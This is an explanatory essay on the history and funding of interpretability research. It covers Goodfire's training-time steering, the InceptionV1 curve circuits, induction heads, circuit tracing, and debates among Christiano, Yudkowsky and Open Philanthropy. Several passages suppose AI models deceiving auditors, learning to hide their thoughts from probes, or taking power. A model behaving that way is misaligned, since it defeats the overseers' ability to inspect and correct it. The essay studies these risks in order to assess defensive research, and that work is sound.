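By 2026 Goodfire, a company that develops and sells interpretability technology, was trying to base AI development on understanding models rather than on trial and error. Thomas McGrath, who had earlier worked at DeepMind on learning from AlphaZero, set out the company's plan in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay published on 5 February 2026. The essay describes ordinary training as expensive guess-and-check, in nearly the same terms that Olah had used. Developers train a model, test it, change something and train again. McGrath wants them to see what a model is about to learn from each example and decide whether to allow it.

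Suppose a model trains on arithmetic solutions written in the voice of a pirate. It gets better at arithmetic, and it also starts talking like a pirate. Training works out a gradient g, which represents how the model's activations should change. Goodfire compares it with the features that a sparse autoencoder has found in the model. In simplified form, each feature gets a score:

score = average over the text of a × (d · g)

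Here a is the feature's activation at a given point in the text, and d is the direction that represents the feature. Using invented numbers, if the arithmetic feature has an activation of 2 and matches the gradient by 0.5, it scores 1. If the pirate feature has an activation of 3 and matches by 0.4, it scores 1.2, so this example would teach the pirate feature slightly more than the arithmetic feature.

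A developer could now try to teach a model the arithmetic without the pirate style. Simply deleting the pirate direction from the gradient doesn't work, because the model learns the same thing another way. McGrath writes that other algorithms do work, and calls the principle behind them "not fighting backprop", after *backpropagation*, the procedure that computes the gradient. He imagines a second model that monitors every training step and uses a written constitution to choose which lessons the first model keeps.

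If this worked on a large scale, it would strongly support the 2019 argument. Models sometimes learn unwanted lessons that nobody notices in the data, and developers can't easily anticipate them all, so choosing what a model learns would be real progress on alignment. But Goodfire also promises learning from fewer examples and a "dramatically better return to scale", meaning more improvement for the same computing power. Those are capabilities gains. Olah and Hubinger had said that the upside and the downside of deliberate design would arrive together, and Goodfire offers both in the same product.

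So far the methods handle fairly simple behaviours, and McGrath openly acknowledges that the science is incomplete. Investors were more confident, and Goodfire had just raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to *Don't Fight Backprop*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with McGrath and his colleague Dan Balsam. *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Sequoia Capital's interview with Goodfire's Eric Ho, predicts that interpretability will support everything from selecting training data to checking safety. By June 2026, Goodfire was publishing work on how to reveal and shape, before training starts, what a model will learn.

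The most prominent objection concerned auditing, which Olah's argument relies on whether or not deliberate design succeeds. As with feedback on process, an auditor can't fully trust a tool that developers have already used to shape the model, so successful deliberate design could destroy the benefit that was supposed to hold in every case. That would be a serious loss for auditors. Amodei wrote in 2025 that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception in truly real-world situations, partly because people couldn't catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts.

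Goodfire replied with an experiment that trained a model to make fewer things up. It assigned rewards using a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads activations. The probe read a copy of the model that training didn't change, so the model had to change what it wrote to earn rewards and couldn't just rearrange its internals. This held up over billions of words and word fragments. Afterwards, the probe could still detect made-up claims in the trained model itself, which surprised McGrath.

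The result is encouraging, and it contradicts the view that training on an interpretability tool always ruins the tool. However, it comes from the company that hopes to sell the method, and making up a date is not an attempt to hide something. McGrath also proposes keeping some tools for training and others for testing. He acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent features, so a model that learned to evade one might evade the rest.

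McGrath wrote that any such solution would need extensive testing before anyone used it to train a leading model, and that Goodfire was not trying to build self-improving AI. Critics asked how a company worth over a billion dollars would make a profit without eventually helping the leading developers. McGrath answered that those developers would be terrible customers, since there are few of them and they could easily copy the technique. One critic replied that the developers could also buy Goodfire.

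Other safety researchers thought the alarm was premature. One, who had worked on such methods, pointed out that all training pushes a model towards some imperfect measure of what people want, and saw no reason in principle to rule out measures taken from a model's internals. The researcher worried most that developers would retrain the probe repeatedly during training, which might produce a model that no probe can read. Another participant feared that companies would adopt any useful technique unless somebody had already proved that it taught models to hide things, which would put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Both wanted evidence on whether an auditor with fresh tools can still read a model after this kind of training.

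## 2020 to 2022: the circuits results that made the programme credible

Filan had complained that readers of the 2019 post had to take its optimism on trust. Olah's team at OpenAI began publishing evidence in March 2020, in a series of Distill articles about the image classifier InceptionV1. The articles examined whether people can understand a network at all, and the case for robust benefit depends on the answer.

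Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, opened the series with three claims:

1. Features are the basic units of a neural network. Each one corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and is often just a single neuron.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study rigorously and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

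"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) called its three claims about neural networks speculative and compared them with three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

The claim that different networks learn similar features had the least evidence behind it. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors and one other simple feature in several well-known image networks, and called this evidence anecdotal. The claim matters to auditors because they would have to start almost from scratch with each new model if every model had its own features.

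Still, critics now had specific claims to dispute. Olah and colleagues argued that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. Hubinger recommended the article in an Alignment Forum post, also called *Zoom In*, and thought its claims were concrete and testable enough that people might build a field on them.

### Ten neurons for curves

The team's most thorough test case was a family of ten curve-detecting neurons in one of InceptionV1's early layers. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, chose them partly because artificial curves are easy to draw and because the neurons are only a few layers from the input, so researchers can trace everything that feeds into them. Curves were also a good subject for persuading sceptics. Most researchers accepted that networks detect edges, but many doubted that they have neurons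 for ears or faces, and curves lie between the two.

Feature visualization always produced curves for these neurons, even when the procedure rewarded variety. Photographs were harder to interpret because many of those that activated one neuron most strongly showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. Cammarata therefore sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing how the neuron had responded to them, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way, and pictures with no curve. When the neuron responded strongly, the picture reliably contained the right kind of curve.

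It was less clear what caused the neuron's weak responses. When the team weighted pictures by how strongly the neuron responded, curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of its activity. They attributed the rest to noise and labelling errors. There were certainly some labelling errors, since many pictures in which Cammarata had seen no curve turned out to contain a faint one. After hundreds of pictures, he was seeing afterimages and found it hard to trust his eyes. But some weak responses could also have come from a second function, and Cammarata and colleagues concluded only that any such function would have to be rare.

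Drawn curves gave cleaner results. Some raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. When the team gradually rotated a picture, one neuron stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation started. However, a barely visible change to a drawn curve could shift the response by several standard deviations. A description that holds for ordinary pictures may therefore fail for pictures altered on purpose, and an auditor may have to consider both.

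The team expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. They weren't discouraged, because they had understood the basics at first glance. They spent most of the time checking that first impression and working out the details, and an auditor can't safely skip the checking.

### From the weights to a hand-made copy

A neuron's responses don't show how the network produces them. InceptionV1 builds these curve detectors mainly from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. The weights between an early curve detector and a later one form a 5-by-5 grid, one weight for each position where the early detector might respond. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve in the right places. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights in those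 places.

A small invented example has three positions, all lying along an arch. At each position, the later neuron gives a weight of 1 to an early detector for arches and −1 to an early detector for upside-down arches. A complete arch activates the arch detector at all three positions, for a total of 3. An upside-down arch gives −3, which the network turns into 0. A wavy line with two arch-like pieces and one upside-down piece gives 2 − 1 = 1. Anyone who knows the weights can calculate these results without showing the neuron any pictures.

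For *Curve Circuits* (2021), the team used what they had learned about the algorithm to rebuild the circuit, setting its weights by hand. The copy responded to drawn curves much like the original neurons. Olah wrote *Interpretability*, published by Bergal and Beckstead (2021), for Open Philanthropy's 2021 request for research proposals. In it, he said the curve circuit had about 50,000 parameters, or adjustable numbers, and called it the largest circuit reverse-engineered so far. The language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 3.5 million times as many.

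In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a preliminary test in which the team put the copy inside InceptionV1. Setting the curve neurons to zero reduced the network's accuracy by 3.3%, and replacing them with the hand-written version recovered about half of the loss. The copy didn't meet Goh's 2019 standard of no lost accuracy, but it is impressive that hand-written weights worked at all inside a trained network.

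Christiano thought that replacing parts of a network without making it worse was the right goal, and that success would be stronger evidence than anything else people thought they knew about neural networks. But he thought the sample in this test was small enough that the result could be noise, though he doubted that all of it was. If the 3.3% means percentage points, the total loss in a test on 1,000 pictures would be 33 pictures, and the recovery 16 or 17.

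He also suspected that recovering half the loss might be easier than it sounds, because setting a neuron to zero can do a lot of damage. Suppose a neuron's activation usually lies between 4 and 6, and the next layer has learned to subtract 5 from it. Zeroing the activation then makes the result about 5 too low on every picture. Replacing the neuron with a constant 5 would repair most of that damage, even though a constant contains no information about curves. A hand-written copy that got only the average level right could therefore recover much of the accuracy without capturing the algorithm. Comparing the copy with a constant would help show whether it had captured more than the average.

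Christiano also worried that curve detectors might be one of the easiest circuits, and that replacing even one random neuron could be much harder. He wanted somebody to "finish the job" and expected more work on the same neurons to give better results, since the copy worked in greyscale and the original in colour.

Later work showed that the list of curve detectors was incomplete too. The original ten neurons left gaps at some orientations, which the team partly explained by other neurons that respond to two orientations at once. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to search the same layer and found additional curve detectors in several of the gaps. Each was a combination of neurons, so it could not have been found by examining neurons one at a time. One of the neurons with two orientations split mainly into a separate feature for each curve,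 plus a feature for both that shrank when Gorton changed the settings.

Gorton presented these as early examples, not a systematic survey. They support the 2020 claim that features are directions, but they also show how much a careful study can miss. Curve detectors were probably the best-understood neurons in InceptionV1, yet a neuron-by-neuron search still missed some of the features.

### Thirty percent of one network

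In his 2021 text for Open Philanthropy, Olah estimated that researchers had reverse engineered about 30% of InceptionV1, by neuron count. He called InceptionV1 by far the closest thing to a fully reverse-engineered model, but also wrote that nobody fully understood any nontrivial network.

One of Olah's definitions of fully understanding a neural network works like a proof by induction. Researchers need a theory of what every neuron does. For each neuron, they assume their theories of the previous layer are correct and show that the weights then produce the behaviour they expect. If every step holds, they have explained the whole path from the pixels to the answer. Olah thought the same process could verify certain claims about safety.

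By this standard, explaining 30% of the neurons is much less than 30% of the way to explaining the network. If the explained neurons were scattered at random, a neuron that depends on three others would have all three explained less than 3% of the time. Christiano noted that there were very few examples of deep understanding outside low-level vision, so the actual explanation was most complete near the pixels, far from the network's final decision. The standard of evidence also varied widely within the 30%, because the team wrote whole articles about some neurons and spent only a few minutes on many others.

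Mixed neurons, which Olah and colleagues had found in 2017 and now called polysemantic, were a further difficulty. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and a reader can't tell which of them matter. The researchers called the sharing of neurons between features superposition.

In 2021 researchers also found *multimodal neurons* in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. These neurons respond to the same subject in pictures and in written words. Olah writes that some neurons related to religion, mental health, disability, pregnancy and parental status, among other personal attributes. A neuron for Asian culture made the phrase "I feel pressured" more likely, and a neuron for LGBT topics did the same for "I feel accepted".

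Olah called this a proof of concept, because research on bias tended to focus on a few categories such as race and gender. A tester working from those categories might not have thought of parental status. The finding is more relevant to safety than anything the team had learned about curves, since people had looked inside a current model and found possible problems they hadn't expected. But a model must represent pregnancy somehow to recognise a caption about it, so the neuron alone doesn't show that the model treats pregnant people unfairly. Ordinary tests can measure the bias once someone knows to check for it, so interpretability was mainly useful here for finding what to check.

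### Language models small enough to read

The circuits work had studied image models, but the models that most worried safety researchers were increasingly language models, which depend on attention. InceptionV1 doesn't have attention. Olah had by then moved to Anthropic, which published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The paper started with models that had at most two layers of attention and no ordinary layers of neurons. GPT-3 has 96 layers and uses both attention and ordinary layers of neurons.

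A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each attention layer contains several *attention heads*, which move information from one token's position to another. In a model with only one layer, a head mostly stores patterns of three tokens. For example, if "keep" came earlier and the current token is "in", the head makes "mind" more likely to come next.

Elhage and colleagues could read such patterns directly from the weights, which let them explain some mistakes that would puzzle someone who saw only the model's output. A head stores a pattern in two separate parts. One determines which current tokens, such as "in" and "at", draw on an earlier "keep". The other determines which next tokens that "keep" makes more likely, such as "mind" and "bay". A head that has learned both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" therefore also makes "keep in bay" and "keep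 at mind" more likely.

Even this tiny model is too big for anyone to know in full. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a complete table for one part of one head has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues knew what algorithm the model ran but couldn't keep all of its contents in mind, and they compared this kind of understanding to knowing how to query a large database.

In models with two layers they found induction heads, which later inspired the design of H3. In the short sequence A B C A, an induction head makes B more likely to come next, because B followed A the first time:

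| Position | Token | Token before it | Matches the current A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | A | yes |
| 3 | C | B | no |
| 4 (current) | A | C | no |

A *previous-token head* in the first layer fills in the third column by recording at each position which token came before it. The induction head, in the second layer, compares the current token with that column. It finds a match at position 2, where the token is B, and raises the probability of B. The column has to be complete before the induction head can use it, so an ordinary one-layer model can't do this.

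The rule works for any A and B. Elhage and colleagues tested it on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing common phrases doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right positions. This is strong evidence that the researchers had found an actual algorithm. However, they had made little progress on the ordinary neuron layers, which contain about two-thirds of the parameters in a standard language model.

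### From two layers to 13 billion parameters

A mechanism in a toy model matters more if large models rely on it too. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads are responsible for most *in-context learning*, a language model's tendency to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured this in 34 models by comparing how well each predicted the 500th token of a text and the 50th.

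In models with more than one layer, this advantage grew abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same short period.

The models' successes and mistakes changed as the mechanism predicts. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which comes up several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

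Olsson and colleagues also tested whether induction heads cause in-context learning or only appear alongside it. They changed the model design so that a head could match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models, which otherwise barely develop in-context learning, then developed it, and deeper models developed it sooner. In another experiment, the researchers removed heads from small trained models. In those with only attention layers, almost all of the in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads.

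They had no such removals for their large models, and sometimes had only about 15 snapshots from all of training. They rated their own evidence as follows.

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with neuron layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

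Olsson and colleagues gave some suggestive examples from a model with 13 billion parameters. One head that copied random sequences also linked words to their translations in English, French and German. Another helped to sort invented lines into categories, such as a colour with an animal or a month with a fruit, and directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right category. These heads clearly did more than literal copying, but selected examples can't show how much of the model's in-context learning such heads account for.

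"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also gives a plausible alternative, which is that a model may be gaining a general ability to combine heads from different layers during the same short period. Induction heads would then be only one of several mechanisms to appear at that point, and in a large model the others might matter more.

Later experiments filled part of the gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports removing all the induction heads from language models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and testing them on artificial sequences. The two smaller models performed no better than chance. The largest did much worse than before but stayed above chance, possibly because it had other ways to do the task. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference to any of the models. This is causal evidence from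 much larger models than those Olsson and colleagues had tested that way, though the task seems well suited to induction heads.

Researchers now partly understand how induction heads form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a simplified model trained on a minimal task. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights, and found in experiments that only three of these account for the induction head. The training time before the induction head appears grows with the square of the length of the text. If similar laws held for dangerous abilities in real models, developers could predict when those abilities would appear, but so far this one covers only a very simple ability in a very simple model.

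### Circuit tracing

By 2025 Anthropic had a method that worked on the neuron layers. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes how researchers replaced these layers with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them, then traced how the replacement's features led to an answer. They developed the method on an 18-layer model and, in a companion paper, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison (2025) highlights the companion paper's finding that the same prompt in three languages activated similar circuits.

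That is a large advance on ten curve detectors in only five years. It also introduced a new source of error, because the graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same answer as the original through different steps. When Anthropic released the software, it wrote in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) that the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps.

Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, an independent summary of the research, reports that the method gives a satisfying account for only about 25% of prompts, and therefore recommends it for exploration but not for analysing prompts in bulk. The graphs show what information a head moves, but not why it attends to one position and not another. For an induction head, a graph could show that the model copied B from earlier in the text, but would leave out the interesting part, which is that the model found B by matching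 the A before it.

An auditor who used the method on 40 worrying answers could expect a satisfying account of about ten. If the failures were random, the auditor could reword the other prompts and try again. Failing mainly on complicated answers would be much worse, because those are probably the ones an auditor most needs to understand. Christiano had raised a similar concern in 2021, fearing that as models grew, their most readable parts would become easier to understand while their least readable parts became harder. He thought research should aim at the least readable parts. If he was right, researchers could publish better examples every year without coming any closer to understanding the parts that matter most for safety.

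## 2021 and 2022: why rival researchers and funders agreed on it

In a 2019 forum discussion, Rohin Shah argued that interpretability suits a future in which *takeoff*, the period when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, is gradual. In that case, Shah argued, people will want ordinary engineering practices, and tools for looking inside a system are probably the most obvious ones to try. Shah expected such practices to work well because they usually do. But interpretability was unlikely to satisfy anyone who expected a sudden jump or wanted proof that an AI was safe.

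Ordinary engineering makes things highly reliable but not perfect, so Shah's argument also requires that people survive the first failure. If inspectors have a 99% chance of catching each dangerous model and developers build a hundred of them, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. That model might cause an accident that people learn from if takeoff is gradual, but they might not get the chance to learn if takeoff is sudden.

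The commenter Shah was answering also supported interpretability, but for different reasons. This commenter wasn't sure how takeoff would go and wasn't very optimistic about any approach to safety, so wanted people to try many long shots. The commenter could believe that interpretability would help people notice a misaligned AI, but doubted the stories in which it helped them align one. Shah suspected that Olah, Hubinger and Filan wouldn't defend the research on Shah's grounds either. All of them supported the work, so they agreed that it would do more good than harm, but they disagreed about why and how much.

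Interpretability would do no good in some futures. The commenter worried that companies would deploy AI systems under competitive pressure and gradually push civilisation off course. Shah agreed that interpretability wouldn't help if every AI sincerely served its users while competition made those users give up everything they valued except productivity, since an auditor would find nothing wrong with any of the models.

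### Christiano becomes more optimistic

Paul Christiano's support is more telling than most because he had once been less interested. In January 2021 a forum post, *Transparency and AGI safety*, argued at length for the research. One commenter wondered whom it was meant to persuade, since many safety researchers already agreed, and named Christiano as a well-informed person who was less keen. That November, in *Comments on OpenPhil’s Interpretability RFP*, Christiano wrote that he was significantly more optimistic about mechanistic interpretability than he had been four years earlier. He credited Olah with championing it in the meantime.

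Christiano feared that a powerful AI would deliberately do something destructive, and his simplest argument was that interpretability would give people a clearer warning. People who understood the AI's thinking would probably not be surprised, because they could see that it behaved well only in situations like those in its training. He allowed that a warning might not be enough to get anyone to fix the problem, but he thought even a partial understanding could help settle disputes about how models will behave in new situations.

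He had also noticed that interpretability kept coming up in plans for training safe AI. People might use it to find cases where a model would behave badly, to make sure a model never develops deceptive intentions, or to learn what a model knows so they can judge its answers. *Transparency and AGI safety* similarly observes that all 11 proposals Hubinger compared in 2020 seemed to need either enough interpretability or *myopia* to keep a model pursuing the intended goal. Myopia roughly means that the model cares only about its immediate task.

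Nobody knew which plans would work, so Christiano took the overlap between them as a sign that interpretability mattered. The overlap is a good reason to work on interpretability, but it doesn't show that interpretability can do what the plans need.

Christiano shared the worry that training a model against interpretability tools would teach it to hide its thoughts, and he didn't know whether any tool could withstand such training. He thought a model might also start hiding its thoughts without being trained to, but he guessed that this would be extremely hard and that careful observers would probably notice it happening. In either case, he thought people would still get a warning and learn a great deal from weaker models.

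He worried less than many people about whether interpretability would scale to large models. He thought the bottleneck was that researchers almost never understood anything in a network well, rather than that good methods worked only on small networks. In the long run, he thought people could very likely automate the steps a human takes to understand a network, cheaply enough for the largest models. Much of his optimism depends on this guess, but he called his comments off-the-cuff and said he had almost no first-hand experience of interpretability research.

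Christiano mentioned a "consensus about the centrality of interpretability" only in passing, while recommending that a newcomer finish the work on curve detectors. He worried that this would be hard and that nobody would appreciate it, but he was less worried than he would have been a few years earlier because of the consensus and growing interest in alignment. Christiano was reporting only his own impression, but the commenter in January had a similar one. When the post's author asked why so few people were doing the research if that was true, the commenter cited personal fit and said that without other alignment research, nobody would know what to look for inside a model. Apparently, many people thought the work was valuable but not the best use of their own time.

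### Too little, too late

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was far gloomier. In September 2021 he answered questions from a mostly anonymous group in a private chat, published that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. When someone asked how he felt about the safety community, he replied that Olah was "going to get far too little done far too late". He expected that when developers faced an AI they couldn't align and needed to know "okay but was the AGI plotting to kill us or not", interpretability researchers would instead show them an interesting pattern from somewhere deep in the network.

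In the same answer, Yudkowsky called Olah exceptional for at least trying to do work that could lead to something important. He thought most of the field's other work was fake, pointless or predictable. He also credited Christiano with trying to have foundational ideas, but said all of those ideas were wrong.

So two people who disagreed sharply about alignment both approved of the same research, but they could still have expected hugely different benefits from it. Suppose an optimist believes a research programme will cut the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 25%, and a pessimist believes it will cut the risk from 99% to 98.9%. The optimist expects fifty times as much benefit. Yet if the pessimist thinks every other programme achieves nothing, the pessimist will also rank this one first. Yudkowsky's praise was comparative in this way. A funder who heard only that both men approved of Olah's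 work would learn almost nothing about how much to spend on it.

They disagreed mainly about how much time there was and how hard the problem was. Yudkowsky expected that once one group had built AGI, another would build an unaligned one between three months and two years later, leaving very little time to finish the tools. One participant objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky replied that the participant probably expected more time and an easier problem than he did. He expected the result to be many papers on small problems and a dangerous model that nobody could interpret.

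He also did not say that the research was harmless. Earlier in the chat he had complained about AI research in general, saying that researchers publish for status and higher salaries, and that each publication uses up some of the time remaining before AGI. His colleague Nate Soares extended the worry to interpretability in 2023 in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, while describing himself as a long-standing public supporter of the research. Soares supported it because he thought it was one of the best ways for many people to improve humanity's chances by working at the same time, a step at a time.

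Interpretability appeals strongly to funders because they can pay a hundred people to study a hundred circuits, whereas they can't easily buy more people with rare insights. Yudkowsky didn't think more money would obviously help, because in his view it just produced more low-quality work.

### Problems nobody thought to test for

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for alignment research on deep learning systems. Academics, companies and independent researchers could apply until 10 January 2022, normally for up to $1 million over two years. Interpretability was one of four research directions, alongside measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, and making AI truthful and honest.

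Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead, who ran the request, found it plausible that AI would do the vast majority of productive work later this century, and feared that systems with the wrong objectives would take power from people. They hoped interpretability would reveal failures that nobody had anticipated and help with models that do well in training but competently pursue the wrong objective in new situations.

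Olah wrote the interpretability section, which Bergal and Beckstead posted on the Alignment Forum. He began by dividing safety problems into known and unknown ones. Developers can anticipate a known problem or easily see it in a model's behaviour, so they can test for it and probably train it away with human feedback. Olah thought it was much less clear how they would deal with problems that nobody thinks to test for, of which deceptive alignment is the extreme case.

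Ordinary testing can miss a rare flaw even when no deception is involved. Suppose a flaw appears in one conversation in 100,000. A developer who runs 1,000 random tests has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but if the model has a million conversations a day, the flaw will appear about ten times a day.

Programmers face the same difficulty and don't rely on tests alone. They review one another's code, engineer it carefully and sometimes verify it systematically, all of which they can do because people can read code. Olah argued that if researchers could turn a network's parameters into readable algorithms, they might catch safety problems in the same way. He listed what a project's methods should do:

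- Connect the network's parameters to algorithms that people can understand.
- Aim for a rigorous account of something narrow before a looser account of a whole model.
- Be able to find algorithms nobody expected, without assuming in advance what the network computes.
- Work on standard, widely used networks.
- Offer a plausible path to a full understanding.
- Need an amount of human effort that doesn't explode as models grow.

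The third requirement follows from the argument about unknown problems, because a tool that searches only for what its maker expects can't find unexpected ones. However, the full list describes Olah's own programme quite closely. He was open to other ideas but thought that most good proposals would resemble the circuits work. Open Philanthropy had sensibly taken its criteria from the person who knew the subject best, so the request is weak evidence of a second, independent judgement in the programme's favour.

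Olah recommended new features and circuits as starter projects because they carried "comparatively low research risk". A newcomer could reliably find a new feature, study the circuit behind it and get a fairly interesting result. A few weeks earlier, Yudkowsky had complained that people like projects that they know will succeed and lead to a publishable paper, and that this rules out all real research from the beginning. He was criticising the field as a whole and Olah was advising beginners, so the two statements don't quite contradict each other. But Yudkowsky saw the predictability that Olah recommended as a symptom of what was wrong with the field.

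The main weakness Olah admitted was that the circuits approach might never scale to large models. He hoped researchers would find some structure that reduced the work, and gave a hypothetical example in which 0.1% of a model handles all its social reasoning, so any attempt to mislead people would show up there. In a model the size of GPT-3, that 0.1% would be 175 million parameters, still 3,500 times as many as in the curve circuit.

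Open Philanthropy required applicants to explain how their project would reduce the risks, and promised to examine their answers critically. It didn't ask whether their results might also speed up AI. The request therefore shows that a major funder expected interpretability to do good, but not that anyone there had weighed the possible harm, though they may have done so in private.

### What the money paid for

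In April 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $14,459,002 for projects across all the directions, according to its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. It updated the total to $15,700,072 in March 2024. The five interpretability recipients on the revised list are David Bau at Northeastern University, Eugene Belilovsky at Concordia, Ruth Fong at Princeton, Surya Ganguli at Stanford and Roger Grosse at Toronto.

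Only part of the $15.7 million went to interpretability. Open Philanthropy didn't publish a breakdown, but five of the 23 named recipients were funded for interpretability. If all 23 had received the same amount, interpretability would have got about $3.4 million. At the normal limit of $1 million a project, the five projects could have got no more than $5 million. Truthful and honest AI had eight recipients and human feedback had seven, so Open Philanthropy treated interpretability as one of several promising areas.

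Some later grants were specifically for interpretability. Open Philanthropy gave Northeastern another $562,128 over two years for Bau's research on interpreting large language models, then followed this with $1,095,017 (Open Philanthropy, 2024). It also gave Harvard $1 million for work led by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, who planned to study how far language models have developed internal models of the user and of themselves.

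Much larger sums went to Redwood Research, a new alignment organisation in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy gave it four grants in 2021, which came to $9.42 million, and Open Philanthropy added $10.7 million in August 2022. That is more than the entire request for proposals, but all of it was general support. (By July 2022 Redwood had also received nearly $1.3 million from another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to EA Forum's *Redwood Research*.)

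In October 2021, when Redwood Research answered questions from the public, the project it discussed most was an attempt to train a language model never to continue a story in a way that described someone getting injured. That project had little to do with reading circuits. By June 2022, Redwood had an interpretability effort under its chief technology officer, Buck Shlegeris, according to Clearer Thinking's introduction to an interview with him. The following winter, Redwood called the work "a particularly promising research direction". The 2021 grants therefore went to a group of people who later chose to work on interpretability.

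At least one of them, Shlegeris, regrets it. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation with Greenblatt released in January 2026, he said that what they should have done was "not do interpretability, basically". He still thought one of their papers had helped the field, if only by showing that things wouldn't work as nicely as people wanted. But he wished they had thought harder about what the plan for AI safety should be and about takeoff speeds, on which Shah's case for interpretability had depended. Redwood's work doesn't seem to have hurt anyone, but Shlegeris thinks the same people could have done better research instead.

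The biggest investments went to Anthropic, which was also building powerful AI. Anthropic (2021) announced in May that it had raised $124 million, and listed better tools for interpreting large models as one of three research aims, along with reliability and human feedback. A year later it raised $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It reported progress in reverse engineering small language models, and wanted tools for looking inside large ones so that people could "be confident that the safeguards actually work".

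Investors in Anthropic had to fund the rest of its work along with its interpretability research. In its 2021 announcement, the company promised "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", and the money it raised in 2022 was for large-scale experimental infrastructure. Interpretability made the company's safety case more convincing and may have helped attract investors who worried about AI. On the differential-progress view, anyone who counts this money in the field's favour must also count any speed-up in AI that it caused.

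The supporters were also closely connected. Christiano sat on Redwood's board with Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, was among Anthropic's first investors, and Olah, who wrote the funder's criteria, worked at Anthropic. Somebody at Redwood estimated in 2021 that only about a hundred people in the world did alignment research out of concern about existential risk. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a community that small and don't imply that anyone acted improperly. But when people hear an argument from the same few colleagues, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had worked it out alone. Yudkowsky is the best evidence that the agreement extended beyond one circle, though he expected the least from the research.

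### Reasons people gave and reasons they probably had

Hardly any of the supporters' stated reasons concerned possible harm. One that did came from the commenter on *Transparency and AGI safety*, who liked to steer people entering AI towards interpretability because it was one of the parts of the field that advanced capabilities least. The case for robust benefit depended on this claim more than any other, but the commenter added it almost as an afterthought and offered no evidence for it.

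Popularity was also a reason. On Filan's podcast AXRP (2023), Stephen Casper said he worked on interpretability partly because lots of people were interested in it and he already had some experience, which he called the "boring and unremarkable" part of the answer. Most scientists could probably say something similar about their own field, but such reasons make the number of people doing the research a poor measure of how many had examined the case for it.

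Other explanations are plausible but have to be inferred. One is that interpretability offered visible progress in a field that had little. A funder could look at a picture of a curve detector, or read that researchers had explained 30% of one network, and feel that the money was achieving something. Olah's remark about low research risk supports this explanation, as does his suggestion that fully understanding a network might make society much more willing to invest. But Open Philanthropy didn't give visible progress as its reason.

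Academic respectability is a weaker explanation. The five interpretability recipients on the revised list all worked at universities, but almost everyone in the other directions did too, so their affiliations don't explain why a funder would prefer interpretability. The subject wasn't especially respectable either. Christiano had feared that careful work on it would go unappreciated. As late as 2025, Christopher Potts wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that people in the field were used to responses ranging "from skepticism to dismissal".

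Low controversy fits the record better. People could support interpretability without believing that AI might kill everyone, or even that it would probably go wrong. *Transparency and AGI safety* considered AGI fairly likely to go well by default, and argued that the research would be useful whether or not it did. The commenter welcomed this as a way to draw in researchers who weren't worried about the risks. Olah's request likewise used bias as its main example of what an auditor might find, as a stand-in for a much broader class of problems. Public money eventually came from people with other concerns. The US National Science Foundation gave Northeastern $9 million for a platform that would let researchers see the internal computations of large language models, which academics couldn't otherwise do.

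Research that nobody objects to attracts support quickly, but that support is hard to interpret. Someone who funds interpretability to reduce bias hasn't judged whether it would help against a deceptive AI, and someone who doesn't expect a catastrophe has little reason to ask whether the research might bring one closer.

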